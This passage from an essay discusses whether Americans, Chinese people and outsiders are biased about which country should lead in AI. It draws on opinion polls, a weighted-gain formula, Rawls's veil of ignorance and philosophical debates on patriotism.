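Many Americans also fear the AI their country is racing to build. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, quotes a Politico poll from September in which 63 per cent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind. People can also want their country to lead without trusting its government. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed.

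### What Chinese people tell pollsters

Public First did not poll in China, where surveys are harder to interpret. In *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*, Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues write that a representative sample is difficult to find, the media are closed and people may censor themselves. In their telephone survey of 1,002 adults between April and June 2025, 48 per cent wanted China to share world leadership and 41 per cent wanted it to dominate.

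Americans seem less keen on dominance. Smeltz and Dong's *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* compares these results with a 2023 survey in which 66 per cent of Americans preferred shared leadership and 22 per cent dominance. This may worry an outsider who fears a dominant China, though Chinese people rarely hear anyone on television argue against their country's rise, and American voters' preference for shared leadership has not stopped their president from calling for "unchallenged" dominance.

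In a survey of 2,506 Chinese adults between October 2025 and January 2026, 73 per cent agreed that the United States posed a threat to China's national security, up from 61 per cent the previous summer (Zeller, Sexton and Liu 2026, *Threat and Opportunity*). Those who saw a threat worried mainly about Taiwan and trade, and only 31 per cent of them worried about American political values. Yet 68 per cent of all respondents thought the two countries had common interests in technological innovation.

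None of these surveys reports how much Chinese people want their country to lead in AI. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities that Corvino and Li (2024, in *Survey*) carried out in April 2024. About 61 per cent disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States". Only 17 per cent were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race.

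Students at China's two most prestigious universities are hardly typical, and these answers are more than two years old. The students had to give an identifier from WeChat, China's main messaging app, to get paid. Corvino and Li admit that the answers on cooperation match their government's position, so some students may have given the safe answer.

More than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents think AI does more good than harm, compared with under 45 per cent of Americans, according to Stanford figures in Asterisk's *China's Last Bus*. But *China's Last Bus* argues that this optimism can hide fear. Chinese state companies had laid off more than 24 million workers by the end of 1999, and many people concluded that anyone who missed the next big change would be left behind for good. Someone who believes this might call AI beneficial out of the same fear of missing out that once made them cram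 English. Researchers can't distinguish that fear from enthusiasm by polling people only on whether AI is good or bad.

### Facts, interests and loyalties

People can disagree about which country should lead because they believe different facts, because they have different things to lose or because they care more about different people. A simple formula separates these:

score = w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + w₃ × g₃

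Here g₁, g₂ and g₃ are what Americans, Chinese people and everyone else would gain if the United States led instead of China, with a negative number for a loss. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ show how much a person cares about each group. A positive score means the person should prefer that the United States lead.

Two people who disagree about the size of a gain cannot both be right. But when the gains differ between groups, people who each look after their own group will disagree about policy without either being mistaken. An American and an outsider could therefore agree about every risk of an AI race and still choose opposite policies. Giving one's own group more weight is not necessarily an error either, although there are limits to how much more is fair.

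The clearest error is to let how much one cares about a country affect what one believes about the facts. An American who wants the United States to win may come to believe, without having looked into it, that its victory would be good for Kenyans too. The philosopher Simon Keller argued in 2005 that patriotism tends to work this way. Patriots want to think well of their country, so they accept flattering evidence too easily and then tell themselves they were being objective.

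Polls seldom show which kind of disagreement they have found. Only 7 per cent of Japanese people trust China to regulate AI. Those who don't may be thinking of Chinese censorship or of Chinese ships around islands that both countries claim, or they may simply dislike China.

In RAND's survey, Americans who said they knew more about AI thought American leadership more important, but they were no more or less worried about China taking the lead. RAND concludes that the worry comes from people's general view of China rather than from fears about AI in particular. That seems plausible, although people rated their own knowledge, and someone can have good reasons to fear Chinese power without knowing much about AI. Pollsters could test for partiality more directly by repeating the endorsement experiment that researchers ran on AI models, changing only which country backs a policy.

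### Would it persuade a fair-minded Chinese citizen?

Many Americans who take AGI seriously would rather their own country built it first. They may have good reasons, or the preference may be unacknowledged patriotism. One way to check is to imagine presenting their argument to an open-minded Chinese citizen who wants things to go well for everybody.

Arguments from fear do badly at persuading people in third countries. If an American says that the United States must get AGI first because China would otherwise use it to threaten Americans, a Chinese citizen can make the same argument with the countries swapped. Most Chinese people already see the United States as a threat. Both may have a reason to want their own side to win, but a Peruvian who listened to both would not know whom to support.

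An American defending their government's record at home might point to individual rights. A Chinese citizen might answer that their village had no electricity when they were a child and that they are now a software engineer, so their government has done more for its people in 30 years than Washington has for Americans. The American could reply that South Korea and Taiwan also grew quickly and then became democracies, and that part of China's growth came from ending the Communist Party's own disastrous policies. But Russia gave up communism too, and its economy collapsed in the 1990s, so the party probably deserves some credit for what it did after ending those policies. This dispute is mostly about how governments treat their own citizens, which is only indirect evidence of how they would treat anyone else.

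Foreigners may have their own history in mind. An Indonesian might bring up 1965 and 1966, when the army and its allies, with American support, killed at least 500,000 people accused of being communists. An American might answer that the famine of China's Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions. Some people think the famine is weaker evidence about the future because Mao did not intend it, while others reply that his intentions made no difference to the people who died. An outsider has reason to worry about both, since the American support suggests how a government may treat foreigners who are in its way, and the famine, which officials were afraid to report, suggests how much harm a government can do by mistake when nobody dares to correct it.

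The strongest arguments give a Chinese citizen a reason to agree. One is that American laboratories are more likely to keep control of a superintelligence, which would matter as much to a family in Chengdu as to one in Chicago. The claim may be wrong, or may stop being true as Chinese laboratories improve, but both families can judge it by the same evidence.

A fair-minded Chinese citizen could also see the point of the argument from free criticism. Chinese writers can discuss the dangers of AI quite freely, but one who published an essay saying that the United States would be the better guardian of AGI would take a much bigger risk than an American who said the same of China. That risk makes it harder for the Chinese government to discover its mistakes. People who suffered forced abortions or heavy fines under the one-child policy might also be easy to persuade that a government can have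 too much power over private life.

An argument can fail this test without being biased. Someone who has read only censored news may reject a sound argument about Xinjiang, and an American who has never heard of the Indonesian killings may dismiss a sound argument about them as propaganda. The test is most useful for catching arguments that seem convincing only because of who is making them.

### Choosing without knowing your nationality

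In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know whether they will be rich or poor, talented or not, so they cannot rig the rules in their own favour. Similarly, we can ask which country someone would want to lead in AI if they did not know where they would live.

In one version, the person behind the veil has an equal chance of being anybody. The weights in the formula are then shares of the world's population, which are about 4 per cent for Americans, 17 per cent for Chinese people and 79 per cent for everyone else. Suppose an American lead makes each American 30 points better off and each Chinese person 30 points worse off. Weighted by population, those effects add up to 0.04 × 30 − 0.17 × 30 = −3.9. The person should therefore choose an American lead only if it makes everyone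 else better off by at least about five points each on average.

This result depends heavily on what Chinese people would lose. If an American lead made no difference to them, perhaps because a less confident Communist Party would treat them better, the person behind the veil could choose the United States even if outsiders were slightly worse off. But outsiders are so numerous that the effect on them will usually determine the choice. Americans and Chinese people rarely give that effect much attention when they argue about who should win.

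Rawls argued that because people behind the veil don't know the odds, they should choose the arrangement in which the worst-off people do best, rather than gamble on averages. Under Chinese dominance, the worst-off might include people in Taiwan who lost their freedom, and under American dominance, civilians in a country the United States bombed. Uyghurs in Xinjiang live under Beijing's rule whichever country leads, so their treatment affects the comparison only if it would change with the leader.

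It is hard to say which of these worst cases is worse. A cautious person behind the veil would probably prefer that neither country could do such things unopposed. They would also strongly want to avoid a superintelligence that no one controls, because it could leave everyone in the worst position at once.

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls applied his veil of ignorance to representatives of whole peoples, rather than to individuals everywhere, to work out how peoples should treat each other. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge, two philosophers influenced by him, argued that the veil should cover every individual, since nobody chooses where to be born. Applied to AI, both versions give most of the say to those outside the United States and China. If each country counted once, those two would make up two votes out of nearly 200.

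The veil of ignorance removes self-interest but does not supply the facts, so a person who has absorbed a flattering picture of the United States or China will still rely on it when reasoning behind the veil.

### How far may people favour their own country?

Most people think parents may spend more on their own child's education than on a stranger's. Some philosophers defend a similar but weaker preference for compatriots. David Miller argues that nations are communities whose members have special obligations to each other. Others argue that citizens owe each other something in return for paying taxes and obeying laws together.

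In 1988, Robert Goodin offered a reason for states to favor their own citizens that even an impartial person could accept. Everyone's needs matter equally, but somebody has to be responsible for each person, much as a hospital assigns each patient to a doctor. States are responsible for their own citizens. On this view, people whose state can't look after them are everybody's responsibility. If AI turns out to be as valuable as its makers expect, the United States and China might owe people in Chad some of the benefits.

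Peter Singer and other critics of partiality reply that saving a life far away is just as important as saving one nearby. Even people who disagree can accept that partiality has limits. A parent may hire a tutor for their child, for example, but may not bribe the examiner. Pogge argues similarly that ties to compatriots can give us extra duties to help them but do not weaken our duty not to harm foreigners.

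In a shortage, the American government could fairly reserve processors for American hospitals, much as a parent can fairly hire a tutor for their child. Knowingly increasing the risk of a worldwide catastrophe to keep its lead would be wrong, more like bribing the examiner. The June order against Fable 5 falls in between. The United States does not owe foreigners its newest models, but it has urged them to build on American technology, and cutting them off without notice can harm those who took that advice.

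Only an extreme preference for one's compatriots could justify a risk that falls on everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that racing ahead would save an average of 500,000 American lives by making a lost war less likely, but would add 0.1 percentage points to the chance of human extinction. With about 345 million Americans and 7.9 billion other people, that added risk would take an average of 345,000 American lives and 7.9 million foreign ones. The net gain would be 155,000 American lives, so racing would be worthwhile only for someone who valued a foreigner's life at less than a fiftieth of an American's. Few defenders of patriotism would accept anything like that ratio.

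### Outsiders take sides too

People whose own country is neither first nor second in AI can still be biased about which country leads. In Pew's 2025 survey, 53 per cent of Australians on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15 per cent of those on the left. In Spain, 54 per cent of adults under 35 trusted China to do so, compared with 21 per cent of those aged 50 and over. People within each country have much the same exposure to both superpowers, so their politics and the news they follow probably explain a good part of these differences.

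Some outsiders' loyalties come from experience. Palestinians who trust China more than the United States on AI may be thinking mainly about American support for Israel. Poles who trust the United States may be thinking about Russia. Both groups have sensible reasons to care which country is powerful, but their answers are weak evidence of which country would write better rules for AI.

Outsiders can also test their own views by reversing the roles. A French minister who says Americans have no right to withhold their best models should ask whether France would share a French one during a cyberattack. A Brazilian who thinks frontier AI should belong to all humanity could ask whether Brazil would accept the same principle for its offshore oil.
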